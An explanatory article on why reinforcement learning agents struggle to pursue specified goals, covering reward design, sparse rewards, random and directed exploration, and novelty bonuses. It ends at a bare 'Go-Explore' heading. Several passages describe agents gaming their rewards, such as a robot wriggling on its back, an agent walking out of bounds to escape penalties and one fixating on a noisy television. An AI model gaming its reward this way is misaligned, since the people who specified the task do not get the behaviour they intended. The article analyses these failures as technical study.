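# Why it is hard to make a reinforcement learning agent pursue a specified goal

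## What does it mean to give an agent a goal through reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trying them out and receiving a number, the reward, after each one. Everything outside the agent's direct control is called the environment. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to build programs that play board games, steer stratospheric balloons and control robots. The designer writes a reward function, a rule that sets the reward after each decision, instead of writing out the behaviour step by step or supplying examples to copy. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that it collects as much reward as possible.

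Reward is therefore the main way a designer can state a goal, but it conveys limited information. An agent can collect a lot of reward without doing what the designer had in mind, or fail to find the reward at all.

### The learning loop

Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes learning as a loop. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its current situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward and enters a new state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. The policy assigns a probability to each available action in each state, so the choice is often partly random.

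States and actions can be almost anything. For a robot arm, the actions might be motor voltages and the states the latest joint angles. For a vat of bacteria that produces a useful chemical, the actions might be target temperatures and stirring rates. But the reward is always a single number. The process that computes it counts as part of the environment, even if it runs inside the robot, because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will.

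This setting is formally called a Markov decision process. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include anything from the past that still affects those probabilities.

In a simple example, an agent starts at one end of a corridor 20 steps long, and the designer wants it to reach the other end. The state is the agent's position. The agent always has the same two actions, one that moves it a step forward and one that sends it back to the start. The reward is 1 when the agent reaches the far end and 0 at every other step. Each episode, or attempt, begins at the start and ends when the agent reaches the far end or has taken 100 steps. At first, the agent has no information about which action does what or whether the corridor has a far end.

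Training aims at the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first step, r₂ the reward after the second, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. As a rule of thumb, the agent's effective horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps, or roughly 100 steps when γ = 0.99, and rewards much further off than that hardly count.

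The discount factor is part of the goal a designer gives an agent. Murphy shows this with a row of five cells. Both end cells terminate the episode, but only one gives a reward of 1. With γ = 0, an action has value only if it reaches the rewarded cell immediately. With γ = 1, an agent in the middle cell gains nothing by heading straight for the reward, since it can move the other way, turn round and still collect the full amount. With γ = 0.9, the shorter route is worth more. A designer who wants the agent to arrive promptly must specify that through the discount factor or some other penalty for delay.

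### Two ways of learning from reward

Most algorithms rely on a value function, which gives the expected return from a state if the agent follows a given policy from then on. A closely related function, usually written Q(s, a), gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

One family of methods estimates these values and derives the policy from them. The best-known member, Q-learning, corrects its estimate after every step:

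Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

The new state is s′, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is a small step size. The expression in the outer brackets is the error, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action, minus the old estimate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally takes a random one. If all the estimates in the corridor start at zero, the first arrival at the far end raises the estimate for advancing from the last position before it. On later visits, some of that value passes back towards the start, one position at a time.

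The other family, policy gradient methods, changes the policy directly. The agent plays out whole episodes, and the algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters (usually the weights of a neural network) so that actions followed by a high return become more probable. This suits problems with continuous actions, such as setting a voltage, where a program cannot list all the options and pick the best. The drawback is that returns are noisy. Each return depends on many actions and a good deal of chance, so the algorithm may need many episodes to find out which actions contributed to a high return. Many methods therefore combine the two approaches and learn a value function as a baseline for judging each return.

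Whichever family a designer chooses, the agent learns from the rewards its own behaviour produces. The reward function may assign a high reward to an excellent course of action, but that reward has no effect on training until the agent happens to try that course of action or something that leads towards it.

### Reward as an indirect instruction

In supervised learning, the most widely used kind of machine learning, each training example comes with the right answer, whereas a reward is more like a score in a game. In the doctoral thesis *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) points out that rewards are attractive because designers don't need to know how to solve a problem as long as they can rate solutions, so their own ability doesn't limit the agent's. This is how a program could surpass the best human Go players.

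The drawback of specifying a goal through reward is that the instruction is indirect. The agent learns to maximise whatever reward it is given, so Sutton and Barto conclude that the designer must arrange rewards such that "in maximizing them the agent will also achieve our goals". The designer controls only the rewards, and the agent's behaviour results from a maximisation process that the designer does not steer and often cannot predict.

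Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* advises using reward to tell an agent what to achieve, not how to achieve it. A chess program should receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. If it were also rewarded for capturing pieces, it might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game.

That works well when the designer cares only about a goal, meaning an end state or outcome, such as a won game or an agent at the end of the corridor. Often the designer also cares about a scenario, meaning a required course of events, such as an order of steps, a way of behaving, or how often something happens. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis et al., 2022) describes a navigation task that has both and is meant to resemble the design of video game characters. The goal is to reach a certain location. On the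 way, the agent must look at a marker 90% of the time, stay off forbidden terrain 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. The agent's final location doesn't show whether it met those requirements.

Rewards also differ in how much guidance they give. A sparse reward is zero almost everywhere and typically comes only with success, like the single 1 at the end of the corridor. A dense reward gives informative feedback at most steps. Irpan's (2018) essay *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* gives the example of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that can run only forwards or backwards and whose reward is its velocity. The robot earns some reward for even a clumsy first movement forwards, and more for a slightly faster one.

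A reward's usefulness to the agent depends on how much information it gives, not on how often it is nonzero. A common reward for escaping from a maze is −1 for every step until the exit. Because this number is the same in every part of the maze, it does not distinguish a step towards the exit from a step away from it.

Designers often mix the two. Roy and colleagues observe that many tasks begin with a sparse, clearly defined condition for success, and that someone then adds a dense reward as guidance. Adding intermediate rewards to speed up learning is called reward shaping.

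### Four steps and three ways to fail

For an engineer with a real task, Roy and colleagues break the work into four steps:

1. Characterise the behaviour the system should show.
2. Write a reward function whose optimal policy, the one with the highest expected return, is that behaviour.
3. Train an agent on it.
4. Evaluate whether the agent behaves as expected.

At first, the trained agent usually doesn't do what the engineer wanted, so the engineer revises the reward and trains it again. Most published research concentrates on the training step and takes the reward function as given. Standard benchmarks encourage this because they come with a reward already written. In an Atari game, for example, the task is to score points, so everyone working on the game uses the same reward. Outside the benchmarks, someone has to write the reward, and how well they write it can decide whether a project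 succeeds.

The sequence can fail in three places. First, the behaviour that earns the most reward may not be the one the designer intended. A designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind, but an agent exploring a large environment will reach others, where the same reward may favour quite different behaviour. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns high reward in a way the designer did not intend.

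Training may also fail to find the best policy even when the reward function is sound, because current algorithms for training neural networks are not guaranteed to reach it. As Roy and colleagues point out, the designer therefore needs a reward that will lead the particular algorithm to a satisfactory policy, not just one that describes the behaviour. A different algorithm may need a different reward.

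An agent can behave badly even when its reward is well written. In HalfCheetah, the reward is forward velocity, a sensible way of asking for a running gait, yet in one training run the robot ended up on its back, pushing itself along. Irpan offers a guess at how this happened. Through random movements, the robot found that falling forwards earned more than standing still, so it learned to do this consistently. It then found that a single burst of force produced a backflip and slightly more reward, and learned to do that too. Once it was landing on its back every time, wriggling along was easier to discover than getting up and learning to run. Each change improved on the one before, but together they led to a dead end, known as a local optimum. Irpan considers local optima much more common than reward hacking, though this is one practitioner's impression from 2018, not based on a count.

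The learned behaviour may also fail to carry over to new situations. Suppose an agent has learned to advance down the corridor every time, and is then put in a second corridor where the effects of the two actions are swapped. The reward function is still correct, and training did find the optimum. But without further training, the agent will keep choosing the action that used to work and never leave the start. Murphy describes the same need to generalize in video games that generate a new level for each episode, where the agent has to learn something that holds across levels instead of overfitting to one. In an unfamiliar setting, an agent may become incompetent. It may also remain competent but pursue something other than the goal its designers rewarded, a failure known as goal misgeneralization.

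The return, which engineers monitor during training, is a poor guide to which of these problems has occurred. If the reward has the wrong optimum, the return can still be excellent. If training has stalled, the return is lower than it could be, but the designer seldom knows how high it could be, and the HalfCheetah on its back was still earning positive reward. If the behaviour will not carry over to new situations, the training figures may look normal. Someone therefore has to watch what the agent does, preferably in situations it has not encountered before.

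### A correct reward and a learnable one

Designers often cannot deal with these failures, or at least the first two, one at a time, because the obvious fix for one tends to cause the other. According to Irpan, writing a reward function is easy enough, but it is hard to write one that "encourages the behaviors you want while still being learnable".

Suppose a robot arm has to stack one block on another. The designer can give a reward only when the block is in place, which specifies the goal with little ambiguity. This sometimes works, but Irpan reports that it often fails because the arm so rarely completes the stack by accident that the algorithm has no success to learn from. The designer can instead reward stages along the way, such as lifting the block, so that the arm soon starts earning reward. But each added term gives the agent something else to maximise, and the combined reward may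 be highest for behaviour that nobody wanted. The designer then adds more terms and adjusts their weights until the right behaviour appears. Irpan concedes that this is occasionally necessary but says he has never felt he learned anything from it.

Much of his essay is dated, but this conflict remains with newer algorithms. Roy wrote in 2024 that a reward function must let the agent learn efficiently and must also lead it to the behaviour its designers intended, and that these two objectives are "often conflictual". The two objectives do not always conflict. For a running robot, velocity is an informative reward and is also close to what the designer wants. The conflict becomes serious when success requires a long series of correct actions and partial progress is hard to measure without rewarding the wrong thing.

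In the corridor, the reward specifies the goal correctly. The agent earns nothing unless it reaches the goal, and with a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, the best policy is to advance at every step, as the designer wants. The open question is whether an agent that begins by choosing between its two actions at random will ever receive the reward of 1.

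## Why does random exploration miss a goal that is rarely rewarded?

An agent that starts with no information about its environment has to come across its first reward by accident. Most training algorithms add some randomness to the current policy and keep no record of which states and actions the agent has yet to try. This is random exploration, which researchers also call undirected exploration, myopic exploration or dithering. It takes a line or two of code and works well on many problems. In the 20-step corridor, though, an agent that picks its actions at random needs about 2.1 million steps on average to reach the far end for the first time.

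### Ways of adding chance

With epsilon-greedy exploration, the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, called the greedy action. With a small probability ε (epsilon), it instead picks at random from all A available actions, so every action has a probability of at least ε/A, however low its estimated value.

Softmax exploration, also called Boltzmann exploration, makes the probabilities depend on the estimates themselves:

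π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/τ)

The sum runs over all the actions a′ available in state s. The temperature τ (tau) controls how random the choice is. A high temperature makes the actions almost equally likely, and a temperature near zero makes the agent almost greedy. Murphy compares the two rules for a choice between two actions, with ε = 0.1 and τ = 1. If the estimates are 4.9 and 5.1, epsilon-greedy picks the lower one 5% of the time and softmax picks it 45% of the time. If they are 1 and 9, epsilon-greedy still picks the lower one 5% of the time, while softmax hardly ever does.

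When actions are continuous, as with a motor voltage, the agent usually explores by adding Gaussian noise to the voltage its policy outputs. The noise is a random number drawn from a normal distribution, so small departures from the policy are common and large ones are rare.

All these rules use only the current policy or value estimates. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022) point out in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* that the rules ignore how uncertain an estimate is. If two actions have equal estimates, they get the same treatment, even if the agent has tried one ten thousand times and the other never. The agent also wastes effort by continuing to sample an action long after the data have shown it to be bad.

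### Why nothing changes before the first reward

Suppose a Q-learning agent starts in the corridor with every estimate at zero. It takes a step and receives a reward of 0. The error that drives learning is then

0 + γ · 0 − 0 = 0

The estimate doesn't change at this step or any later one until the agent reaches the far end, so after a thousand failed episodes the agent's estimates are the same as when it started. Because the estimates are all equal, epsilon-greedy and softmax both choose actions uniformly at random, as *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) notes for the early episodes of a similar problem.

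If a neural network produces the estimates, they start as small random numbers. When every reward is zero, training can only pull them towards zero, so the changes contain no information about where the goal is.

Policy gradient methods run into the same difficulty. After an episode, the basic version changes the policy's parameters θ in proportion to

G · Σ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

Each term in the sum is the direction in parameter space that makes the action taken at step t more probable, and the return G determines how far to move in that direction. If G is zero, the policy doesn't change. In versions that subtract a learned baseline from G, the policy keeps changing until the baseline settles at zero, but those changes are unrelated to the goal.

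Raising the reward at the far end from 1 to 1,000 would make no difference until the agent got there, because every reward it had received would still be zero.

Even after the agent first reaches the goal, basic Q-learning passes value back only one position at a time, and each time the agent has to return to the right position by chance. In the corridor, this takes roughly another 2.1 million steps. Algorithms that store past episodes and train on them repeatedly can avoid most of these extra steps, but the agent must still reach the goal by chance the first time.

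### How long the corridor takes

The wrong action sends the agent back to the start, so it has to choose the forward action 20 times in a row. Let Eₙ be the expected number of steps needed for n forward moves in a row. The agent first needs n − 1 of them and then takes one more step. Half the time that step succeeds, and half the time the agent has to start again. Hence

Eₙ = Eₙ₋₁ + 1 + ½Eₙ, which gives Eₙ = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2

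For n = 20, this is 2,097,150 steps if the agent can continue without interruption. With the corridor's limit of 100 steps per episode, about one episode in 25,600 reaches the end, and the total rises to about 2.6 million steps.

Now suppose the wrong action moves the agent back by only one position, or leaves it in place if it is at the start. The reward is unchanged. A random agent now takes 2 steps on average to gain the first position, 4 more to gain the second, 6 more to gain the third, and so on up to 40 for the last, for a total of 20 × 21 = 420 steps.

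The current policy matters as much as the layout. If the agent explores with ε = 0.1 and its estimates favour the wrong action everywhere, it moves forward only when it acts at random and picks the right action, which has a probability of 0.05 at each step. The table gives the expected number of steps to the far end in each case, ignoring the episode limit and assuming that the estimates don't change.

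| Length of corridor | Effect of the wrong action | How the agent chooses | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Back to the start | Uniformly at random | 2.1 million |
| 40 | Back to the start | Uniformly at random | 2.2 trillion |
| 20 | Back one position | Uniformly at random | 420 |
| 40 | Back one position | Uniformly at random | 1,640 |
| 20 | Back to the start | ε = 0.1, prefers the wrong action | About 10²⁶ |
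| 20 | Back one position | ε = 0.1, prefers the wrong action | About 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 20 | Back to the start | ε = 0.1, prefers the right action | 36 |

The reward is equally sparse in every row. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, write that undirected exploration is effective with dense rewards but that environments with sparse rewards are "almost impossible to solve" this way. This is a fair rule of thumb, but 420 steps is very little for a computer. A task's difficulty depends on how often the exploring agent reaches the reward, not on sparsity alone. That frequency depends on how far a mistake sets the agent back and on what the current policy tends to do. In Go, for example, a program that plays against itself receives its only reward at the end of the game, but one side always wins, so even two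 random players get something to learn from.

Aubret and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the agent acting inconsistently from one step to the next. An agent that changes direction at random cancels out most of its movement and stays near where it began. Murphy describes a simple remedy in which the agent repeats each random action for a random number of steps. If every random choice in the original corridor lasted exactly five steps, the agent would need only four correct choices in a row, and the expected time would fall from 2.1 million steps to 150. Repeating actions helps here only because the correct action is the same at every position.

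### The exponential worst case

In the original corridor, each extra position doubles the expected time. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) contains a well-known example of this kind of growth. A diver starts at the top left of an N by N grid. At every step she sinks one row and moves either left or right, so an episode lasts exactly N steps. A chest in the bottom right corner contains either treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of −1. She can find out which only by moving right at every step. The two actions are unlabelled, and the one that moves her right can differ from cell to cell.

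A diver who acts at random reaches the chest with probability (1/2)ᴺ, so she needs 2ᴺ episodes on average, or about 10¹⁵ for N = 50. But if she remembers which action moves her right in each cell she has tried, takes that action there, and guesses elsewhere, she learns about at least one new cell per episode and opens the chest within N episodes.

Osband and colleagues made exploration harder by adding a penalty of 0.01/N for each move to the right along the diagonal. The penalties total only 0.01 for the whole journey, while the treasure is worth 1, but the diver receives them immediately and the treasure only at the end. Before she has opened the chest, treasure and bomb are equally likely and cancel out, so she estimates that moving right loses a little. An agent that always takes the greedy action therefore never goes to the chest. An agent with epsilon-greedy or softmax exploration gets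 there only if it randomly chooses the move it doesn't prefer at every step.

The same penalty in the corridor would make an agent with no initial preference favour the wrong action wherever it has already tried going forward. The expected time would then rise from a few million steps towards the 10²⁶ in the table.

Valuing information is also not enough if the agent looks only one step ahead. Once the diver knows which action is which in the first cell, moving right from there teaches her nothing new immediately and still incurs a penalty. Osband and colleagues use the term "deep exploration" for methods that accept a loss now to reach a place where they can learn something later. (They reserve "myopic" for one-step information seeking, whereas Dann and colleagues use it for epsilon-greedy and its relatives.) Novelty bonuses are one attempt to get deep exploration from large neural networks.

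### When random exploration is enough

Examples like the diver's show that random exploration can fail badly, but not how often it does. Liu and Brunskill (2018), in *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient*, looked for conditions under which random exploration is sure to work. Their agent acts uniformly at random for a fixed number of steps, learns Q-values from the results, and then switches to the greedy policy. They call this efficient if the number of badly chosen actions grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the size of the problem, for example with the square or cube of the number of states.

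They prove that it is sufficient for a long random walk through the environment to have two properties. No state is exponentially rare, and no severe bottleneck separates one group of states from the rest. The corridor violates the first condition, because the long-run share of time a random walker spends at position i is proportional to 1/2ⁱ. The far end is only 20 steps away, but that helps only an agent that can keep moving toward it.

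Locally symmetric actions, as Liu and Brunskill call them, prevent such rare states. For any action that leads from one state to another, a matching action leads back with the same probability. This is true of the corridor in which a mistake sets the agent back one position, and of most grid worlds, in which an agent moves between the cells of a grid. A random walk then visits each state in proportion to the number of connections it has, so no state is extremely rare.

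Liu and Brunskill use this to explain why epsilon-greedy exploration copes with the Atari game *Pong* but does badly at another, *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to cross several rooms full of traps. Death in that game sends the player back to the start, much as the wrong action does in the corridor. In *Pong*, they argue, the player can undo the effect of one shot with another. Their argument for *Pong* is more an analogy than a proof, because they ignore the ball's speed and the edges of the court and assume a predictable opponent.

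The guarantee is also less useful when there are many states, because it is polynomial in their number. This may be acceptable for a grid with a hundred cells, but a robot with a camera has so many possible states that it could not take even a number of steps proportional to them. Osband and colleagues criticize theory based on tables of states in general for this reason. Liu and Brunskill's conditions also concern only how states are connected, and leave out the rewards and the current policy, both of which affect an agent that learns as it explores.

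### The myopic exploration gap

Dann and colleagues include both. Their starting point is that a learning agent doesn't have to find the best policy in one go. It only has to find something better than what it does now, and then something better than that. So the useful quantity is how easily the exploring agent can discover some improvement on its current policy. They call it the myopic exploration gap and write it α:

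α = max (V(π′) − V(π)) / √c

Here π is the current greedy policy and V is the expected return from the start. The maximum is over all alternative policies π′ and all permissible values of c. The numerator is the improvement π′ offers over π. The number c, which is at least 1, measures how poorly the exploring agent samples the experience it needs. When states can be listed in a table, c must be large enough that π and π′ each visit every combination of state, action and time step at most c times as often as the exploring agent does.

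Suppose an alternative policy would raise the return by 0.5, but the exploring agent follows the same path in only one episode out of 100. Then c is about 100, and this alternative gives 0.5/√100 = 0.05. Another alternative would raise the return by only 0.2, but the agent follows its path in one episode out of four, so it gives 0.2/√4 = 0.1. The second alternative determines α because it is easier to learn about, even though it improves the return less.

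The main theorem says that the number of episodes in which the agent follows a poor policy is at most of the order of

H²d / α²

apart from logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps in an episode. The symbol d stands for a measure of complexity called the Bellman Eluder dimension, which describes roughly how many different kinds of error the value estimates can contain. For a table, it is no larger than the number of state-action pairs. The α in the formula is the smallest gap of any of the poor policies under consideration, since the agent may get stuck at the worst of them. Halving α quadruples the bound.

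Dann and colleagues also prove a lower bound by constructing tabular problems with S states in which epsilon-greedy exploration needs at least on the order of S/α² episodes. The dependence on α therefore does not come from a loose proof. The two bounds differ mainly by a factor of H². Both apply to algorithms that refit their value estimates to all past data after every episode, and the upper bound assumes that those estimates can represent the true values. The theorem does not cover policy gradient methods.

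For epsilon-greedy exploration, c can be as large as (A/ε)ᴴ, because in the worst case the agent must choose the right action by chance at each of H steps. The published corollary prints this bound upside down, as (ε/A)ᴴ, which is below 1 even though c is at least 1 by definition. The proof in the paper's appendix gives (A/ε)ᴴ. With two actions, ε = 0.1 and an episode of 20 steps, the bound is 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶, the same order of magnitude as the wait in the corridor for an agent that prefers the wrong action.

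### Three grid worlds with the same best policy

Dann and colleagues illustrate the role of reward with three versions of a grid world that differ only in their rewards. The best policy is the same in all three. The agent has 13 steps, just enough to reach the goal without a detour.

In one version, the agent receives a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere. For many poor policies, the gap is then ½(ε/A)^(H/2), which shrinks exponentially with the episode length H.

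Another version adds breadcrumbs, small rewards of 1/(2H) placed every B steps along the shortest path. Any suboptimal policy misses a breadcrumb or the goal, and the agent can always collect the next one by changing at most B actions. The gap is therefore at least (1/2H)(ε/A)^(B/2), where the exponent depends on the distance between breadcrumbs instead of the length of the whole route. With four actions, ε = 0.1 and breadcrumbs three steps apart, the factor 1/α² falls from about 3 × 10²¹ without breadcrumbs to at most about 4 × 10⁷ with them. The second number is still large, partly because it is a worst-case guarantee.

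In the remaining version, the breadcrumbs lead away from the goal and into a corner. The agent quickly learns to follow them, since each is only a few steps from the last. Once it collects them all, no small change to its behaviour earns more reward, and the gap is as small as if there were no breadcrumbs. The goal is still worth more than the whole trail, so the reward function specifies the right behaviour. The agent fails because every small change that increased its reward led it away from the goal. Frequent rewards help exploration only if they lead towards the goal, which is the central concern of the theory of reward shaping.

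A grid world with a single distant reward is thus hard to explore in Dann and colleagues' setup, although most grid worlds have the symmetry that Liu and Brunskill consider favourable. The difference is due to the time limit, since Liu and Brunskill's agent can wander until it finds the goal, whereas Dann and colleagues return theirs to the start after 13 steps. A time limit has the same effect in the gentler corridor. With 100 steps per episode, a random agent reaches the end in about one episode out of 12. With only 20 steps, it has no time to correct a mistake, and its chance falls to one in 1,048,576, the same as in the harsher corridor. Shortening episodes to save computing time can therefore make a manageable exploration problem unmanageable, even if the reward stays the same.

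### Settling early on poor behaviour

Misleading intermediate rewards cause a problem like the one the HalfCheetah had when it ended up on its back despite a dense and sensible reward. If Irpan has reconstructed the training run correctly, each small gain in speed took the robot further from a position in which it could have learned to run.

Irpan reports another such case from Reacher, a simulated task in which a two-segment arm has to bring its tip to a target. The reward is based on the distance to the target, so it too is dense. In one run, the network's random initial weights happened to produce extreme outputs, which accelerated the joints as hard as possible and set the arm spinning. A single exploratory action hardly slows a spinning arm. The agent needed several well-chosen actions in a row to stop the arm and discover that holding still near the target earned more, and it never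 took them in that run.

Irpan traces both failures to the agent's data coming from its current policy. If the policy explores too much, the data are mostly junk and the agent learns little. If the policy explores too little, the agent settles on whatever worked first.

Policy gradient methods are prone to the second problem because learning makes the policy less random. Suppose a policy chooses between wriggling, with a return of 1, and running, with a return of 2, and picks running with probability p. For a softmax policy, the gradient towards running is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5. If early training has pushed p down to 0.001, because the robot still fell over whenever it tried to run, the gradient is about 250 times smaller. Running still has the higher return, but the agent almost never tries it.

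This gives some support to Irpan's impression that poor local optima are more common than reward hacking, since they can occur without any flaw in the reward function. The two can look alike on video, since in both the agent earns reward for doing something odd. A designer can often tell them apart by comparing the reward the agent earns with what the intended behaviour would earn under the same reward function. If the intended behaviour would earn more, the agent has failed to find it, but if it would earn less, the reward function is flawed.

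### Penalties that discourage exploration

Designers often add penalties for crashes and other accidents, and an agent may receive these penalties long before it first reaches the goal. Tasrin, Al Nahian and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance*, encountered this in the arcade game *Frogger*, where the player has to cross eight rows of traffic. In one experiment, they trained an agent with Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used policy gradient method. The agent received 400 for reaching the other side, −20 for being hit by a car, and nothing otherwise.

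The agent lost points at first, and then its reward settled at zero. Tasrin and colleagues conclude that it had learned to take no action. Leaving aside discounting, trying to cross is worthwhile if it succeeds more than once in 21 tries, because at that rate the expected gain (400 × 1/21) equals the expected loss (20 × 20/21). But an agent that has never reached the other side has only seen attempts lose 20 points and waiting lose none, so it has no evidence that crossing can succeed.

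A second agent had the same rewards but also received guidance from a network trained on human advice, such as when to move forward and when to step aside. It learned to cross and kept crossing after the guidance stopped, so the reward function was not the obstacle. The evidence comes from a single game, and the researchers inferred the first agent's inactivity from its reward curve, but the explanation fits the numbers.

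Without the penalty for being hit, the agent would have no reason to stand still, but it would also have only a single distant reward and nothing to learn from until it got there. Another option is to penalize waiting. In a different version of the game, Tasrin and colleagues deducted 5 points for waiting in the first row and 1 point for waiting elsewhere, and also rewarded progress from row to row. The unguided agent then did learn, though it improved little in the first 3,000 episodes. Because they changed several rewards at once, we can't tell how much the penalty for waiting helped.

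Such penalties can backfire if the agent has a way to end the episode. Irpan repeats a story from a colleague who was teaching an agent to navigate a room. Negative rewards were plentiful, positive ones were hard to reach, and walking out of bounds ended the episode without further penalty. The agent learned to leave as quickly as possible. Irpan did not see this himself, but the incentive is easy to understand, because leaving let the agent avoid losses, as standing still did in *Frogger*.

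## Does rewarding novelty help the agent reach the goal?

Suppose the agent in the corridor remembers what each action did at each position and always heads for the nearest action it hasn't tried yet. With no episode limit, it reaches the far end within 230 steps even if it guesses wrong at every position, compared with about 2.1 million steps for random exploration. Researchers use the term directed exploration for methods that seek out states or actions because they are new or uncertain.

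The usual method is to reward the agent for novelty. At each step, the training algorithm computes a bonus i and adds it to the task reward e, so that the agent maximises

r = e + βi

where β sets the weight of the bonus. Bonuses of this kind have led to large gains in a few games with very rare rewards and to little or no gain in many others. They also give the agent something to maximise besides the goal.

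### Counting visits

The simplest bonus depends on N(s, a), the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, and equals β/√N(s, a). The hundredth visit therefore earns a tenth as much as the first. The square root comes from statistics, where the uncertainty of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, describe an agent that plans with such a bonus:

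V(s) = max [R̂(s, a) + γ E V(s′) + β/√N(s, a)]

The maximum is over actions. R̂ is the average reward observed so far, and E V(s′) is the expected value of the next state, estimated from past transitions. Because V(s′) includes the bonuses available further on, one untried action at the edge of the known part of the corridor raises the value of every position that leads to it. The agent will therefore travel all the way there to try it, which is what Osband and colleagues call deep exploration. For environments small enough to list in a table, researchers have proved a bound on how far such an agent falls short of the best policy.

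Counting fails in a video game because almost every screen is new. Bellemare and colleagues instead train a density model, which estimates how probable a screen is given all the screens so far. They then check how much one more viewing raises the estimate. If the probability is ρ before the viewing and ρ′ after it, the "pseudo-count" is

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose the model assigns a screen a probability ρ of 0.01. If viewing the screen once raises ρ to 0.0198, the pseudo-count N̂ is about 1. If ρ rises only to 0.0101, the pseudo-count is about 99, because a model already trained on many similar screens hardly changes after one more. The bonus in the Atari experiments was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), which is 0.5 for a completely new screen, 0.05 at a pseudo-count of 1 and 0.005 at 99.

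Their most striking result came from *Montezuma's Revenge*, where random actions earn a reward only about once in half a million steps (Salimans and Chen, 2018, *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*). Most earlier agents had scored close to zero. Within 50 million frames of play, an agent with the bonus learned to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

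Curiosity methods use prediction error as the bonus. The agent trains a model to predict what will happen next and gets a larger bonus where the model's predictions are worse. As the model improves in familiar places, the bonus there falls, so the agent has more to gain elsewhere.

The weakness of rewarding prediction error is that some things never become predictable. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It can't predict where each leaf will go, so it keeps earning a bonus for watching them. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after a television showing static. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the first proposed remedy, from 1991, was to reward the fall in prediction error instead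 of the error itself. Static then earns nothing, since predictions of it never improve. But Pathak and colleagues knew of no practical way to compute that fall.

Their own method has two parts. An inverse model looks at two successive states and predicts which action the agent took between them. To do this, it learns a numerical summary of each state, φ(s), which has no need to include anything unrelated to the agent's actions, such as leaves. A forward model then takes φ(sₜ) and the action and predicts the next summary. The bonus is the forward model's error, multiplied by a scaling factor η:

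i = (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

Here φ̂ is the prediction and φ the actual summary.

This only deals with noise the agent can't influence. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put a television in a maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random picture. The picture helped the inverse model identify the action, so the summary included the picture. In *An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi (2023) report that agents that reached the goal most of the time without the television could no longer find it when the television was there.

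Randomness in the controls can cause the same trouble as the television. Many Atari experiments use "sticky actions", meaning that the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Catacora Ocana and colleagues tested Pathak's method in a maze of seven rooms with a jewel in the last. With normal controls, the agent learned to collect the jewel in nearly every episode. When the previous action repeated 25% of the time, the agent never found the jewel in 40,000 episodes and mostly stayed in the first room. They ran each version only three times, but the difference is very large.

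### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, avoid predicting the future at all. They create a neural network f with random weights and never train it. A second network, f̂, learns to reproduce the first one's output on the screens the agent sees. The bonus is the remaining error:

i = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

The output of f has no meaning, but it is always the same for the same screen, so there is no randomness to predict. The error is high mainly when f̂ has had little training on similar screens, so the error measures novelty.

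In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents with this novelty bonus scored 8,152 on average, compared with 4,753 for an average human player and 2,497 for the same algorithm without a bonus. Burda and colleagues also tried a bonus based on predicting the next screen, but that agent scored only 400. It kept moving back and forth between two rooms because sticky actions made it impossible to predict whether the next step would cross the boundary.

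Random network distillation removes one cause of the noisy TV problem, but an endless supply of new screens can still trap the agent. Catacora Ocana and colleagues report two experiments in which the method's score on *Montezuma's Revenge* fell almost to zero when other researchers added random visual noise to the game. They also describe an agent in a maze with a television that has no randomness. The television's picture is an 8 by 8 grid of cells, each in one of 16 colours, which allows about 10⁷⁷ pictures. The agent kept changing the picture and ignored the maze.

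Burda and colleagues also found that the novelty bonus was seldom large enough to make up for immediate rewards the agent had to give up. The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* has four keys and six doors, each key works only once, and the last two doors block the way out. To finish the level, the agent must save two keys for those doors and forgo the immediate reward for opening others, which it did only rarely and by accident.

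### Go-Explore

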